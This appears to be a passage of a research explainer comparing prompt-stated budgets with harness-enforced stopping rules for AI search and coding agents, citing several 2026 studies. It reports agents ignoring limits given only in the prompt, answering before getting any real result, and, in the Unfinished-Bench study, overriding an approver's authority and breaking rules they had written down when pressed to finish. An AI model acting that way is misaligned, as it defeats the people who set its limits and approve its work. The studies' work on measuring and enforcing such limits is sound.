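Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but not for good reasons. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55 per cent of questions before getting any real result. The stated rule had a partial effect on two models, and the price had a partial effect on one.

Δ was clearly positive for every model only in the conditions with the enforced rule. This is partly by construction, because the harness applied the rule that Δ is meant to detect. The increase in correct answers is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall success rate rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, and its success rate when the tool always failed rose from 0 to 38 per cent.

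Judged by success alone, however, a budget stated in the prompt often did as well as the enforced rule or better. It beat the rule by 9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which tends to answer too early. The budget prompt discouraged early answers, whereas the rule can force an agent to stop but can't make it wait. Qwen2.5-7B did best with the two combined.

Changing the deadline shows how the budget and the rule differ. With a tool that always failed, Qwen3-8B typically answered at action 8 when its budget was 8 and at action 16 when its budget was 16. Its calls per question rose from 5.8 to 12.0, and its success rate went from 20 to 18 per cent. Under the enforced rule, it typically answered at action 6 with either limit. If calls are free and the deadline is known, waiting until the last moment loses nothing. Otherwise the designer pays for many searches that the agent itself rates as useless.

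Claude Haiku 4.5 also did well with a price in the prompt, succeeding on 66.3 per cent of a set of 200 of the questions, compared with 61.1 per cent under the enforced rule. Part of this lead may come from the team's changes to how the harness read the model's replies, which helped in the newer runs. The model still didn't use the evidence to decide when to stop, since at a given step it was about equally likely to answer no matter how long the tool had been failing.

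### What the enforced rule relies on

The enforced rule is a stopping rule in which the designer sets the threshold and the agent judges each result. When the researchers replaced the judgments with random ones that came out "useless" equally often, success fell by 1 to 3 points. But a crude program that counted the words a result shared with the question did about as well as the agents' judgments, at least when the irrelevant results were this easy to recognize.

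Asking for a judgment after every result also uses computation. If each of these short questions counted as a tool call, the enforced rule would exceed the stated budget. The harness can avoid most of this computation by searching the agent's thoughts for phrases that call a result useless. For three of the four open models, this kept success within about 1 point of its level under the enforced rule. Qwen2.5-7B rarely wrote a judgment, so the method seldom worked for it.

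The rule forced an answer after five failures, which suited tools that recovered after at most three. In a further test, the tool recovered after five failures, just as the rule forced an answer, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0 per cent without the rule to 19.7 per cent with it. The preset threshold of 0.8 in the search through 50 options had the same weakness.

The test also rewards guessing. HotpotQA's questions cover public facts that may have been in a model's training data, so a forced answer has a reasonable chance of being right. An agent searching a company's private records would lack that advantage and would do better to report that the search had failed.

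Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with 300 new questions and with a set of factual claims to check. The pattern was weaker but still held when the failing tool returned paragraphs on the right topic. In that case, the agents answered on 2 to 23 per cent of questions after five useless judgments. All these tests used small collections of text and artificial failures, and most of the agents were small models.

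Without help, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that took some account of the evidence in deciding when to stop. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. Even so, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised its overall success from 63.2 to 65.3 per cent, but with 100 questions, a gain that small could be chance. Stronger models may therefore need the rule less, though the evidence for this comes from only one model.

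More reasoning before each action didn't solve the problem. When the tool always failed, Qwen3-32B answered 97 per cent of questions with its reasoning mode on and 11 per cent with it off. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the model with reasoning on answered 47 per cent of questions before getting any real result.

A second search tool helped some agents. The team added a slower backup that always worked, and told the agents to use it if the main tool wasn't useful. By the fourth action, Qwen3-32B had switched to the backup on 95 per cent of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B had done so on only 17 per cent.

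### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

Longer tasks raise the same choice between asking a model to respect a limit and enforcing it. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++. Their own harness, CodeScribe, checks every tool call before running it and enforces caps on the number of calls and iterations. After several failures in a row, it instructs the agent to report what is blocking it. In other runs, the limits appeared only in the prompt, so a model might not follow them.

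In fourteen experiments, a simple loop with enforced limits translated about as many files as a workflow with many agents, at a third of the cost per file. In the loop, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it. The two designs differed in more than their limits, so enforcement may explain only part of the saving. A limit also can't show that the work is finished. To check that, Dhruv and colleagues compare the translation numerically with the original program and have a person approve each stage.

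A harness can also keep an agent going when it would have stopped. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the harness prompts the agent again whenever it stops before completing its task. Completing the task means overriding someone else's authority, for example by going ahead without an approver's signature, so the right choice is to stop and leave it unfinished. In tests of 12 open models, pressure to complete the task led to more rule violations. In most of the runs examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The search experiment showed a similar gap between knowing and acting.

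### Recognizing a simple task

An agent has a reason to stop partway through when a tool breaks, but on an easy task it should plan to do very little from the start. In *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, Yin and Feng (2026) describe an agent asked to edit a personal website with two email links by replacing the second icon with a copy of the first. The edit takes two lines, but an agent may spend several minutes rereading the whole project before making it.

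Yin and Feng measure the waste by comparing the cost of what the agent did with the cost of the cheapest sequence of steps that would have succeeded:

redundancy = (actual cost − minimum cost)/minimum cost.

Resource use combines time, tokens, tool calls and files read. The calculation covered 121 small programming edits in a simulator. The simulated agents followed hand-written policies rather than using a language model, and the policies differed only in how much the agents read and checked.

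| Policy | Edits completed (%) | Average cost | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every file first | 100 | 122.9 | 12.9 |
| Search, edit and test in a fixed order | 66.9 | 17.2 | 1.29 |
| Read the files a search finds and follow their links | 100 | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| Estimate the scope, try, and expand if the check fails | 100 | 18.6 | 0.55 |

The last policy is Yin and Feng's own. It begins with a quick guess about how many files the edit involves, and looks further only if a check of the result fails. Without that second step, it completed only 85.1 per cent of the edits, because some that sounded local also affected other files. The agent can stop early because a reliable check catches its mistakes, but many tasks have no such check.

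The simulation can't settle the question in the title, since one policy reads everything by assumption. In a small test with a real model, GPT-4o made five edits to an open-source library, three times under each of three prompts. Even when told to read everything first, it opened only one to four of the ten files on average. The estimate-and-expand prompt used 18 per cent fewer tokens than the thorough one and 4 per cent fewer than an ordinary prompt. With so few runs, the 4 per cent difference could easily be due to chance.

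There seems to be no direct replication on stronger models. The closest is Bai and colleagues' study of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real software problems with four attempts each. The models tended to use more tokens on problems that human experts rated as harder, but the correlation was only 0.32. About 7 per cent of the problems rated as taking under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated as taking over an hour. This doesn't prove that the models misjudged the problems, because a problem easy for a person may be hard for a model.

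Repeated attempts at the same problem are better evidence of waste. When a model made four attempts, the one that used the second-least computation succeeded slightly more often than the one that used the least, but using more than that brought no clear improvement. In the attempts that used a lot of computation, the models often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

They also tended to spend more on problems they couldn't solve. Compared with the 230 problems that every model solved, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 that every model failed, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognize a hopeless problem and stop. *R³-Bench* (2026) tests a related skill by giving an agent one budget for a mix of easy, medium and hard problems. The agent can check how much of the budget is left, but according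 to the paper's full title, language models struggle with the task.

An agent that could predict its own token use could help set its budget. Bai and colleagues asked the models to inspect each problem and predict how many tokens they would use. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and all the models underestimated. Such predictions might be good enough to warn a user that one task will probably use more tokens than another, but a harness that used them as caps would often cut the agent off before it had finished.
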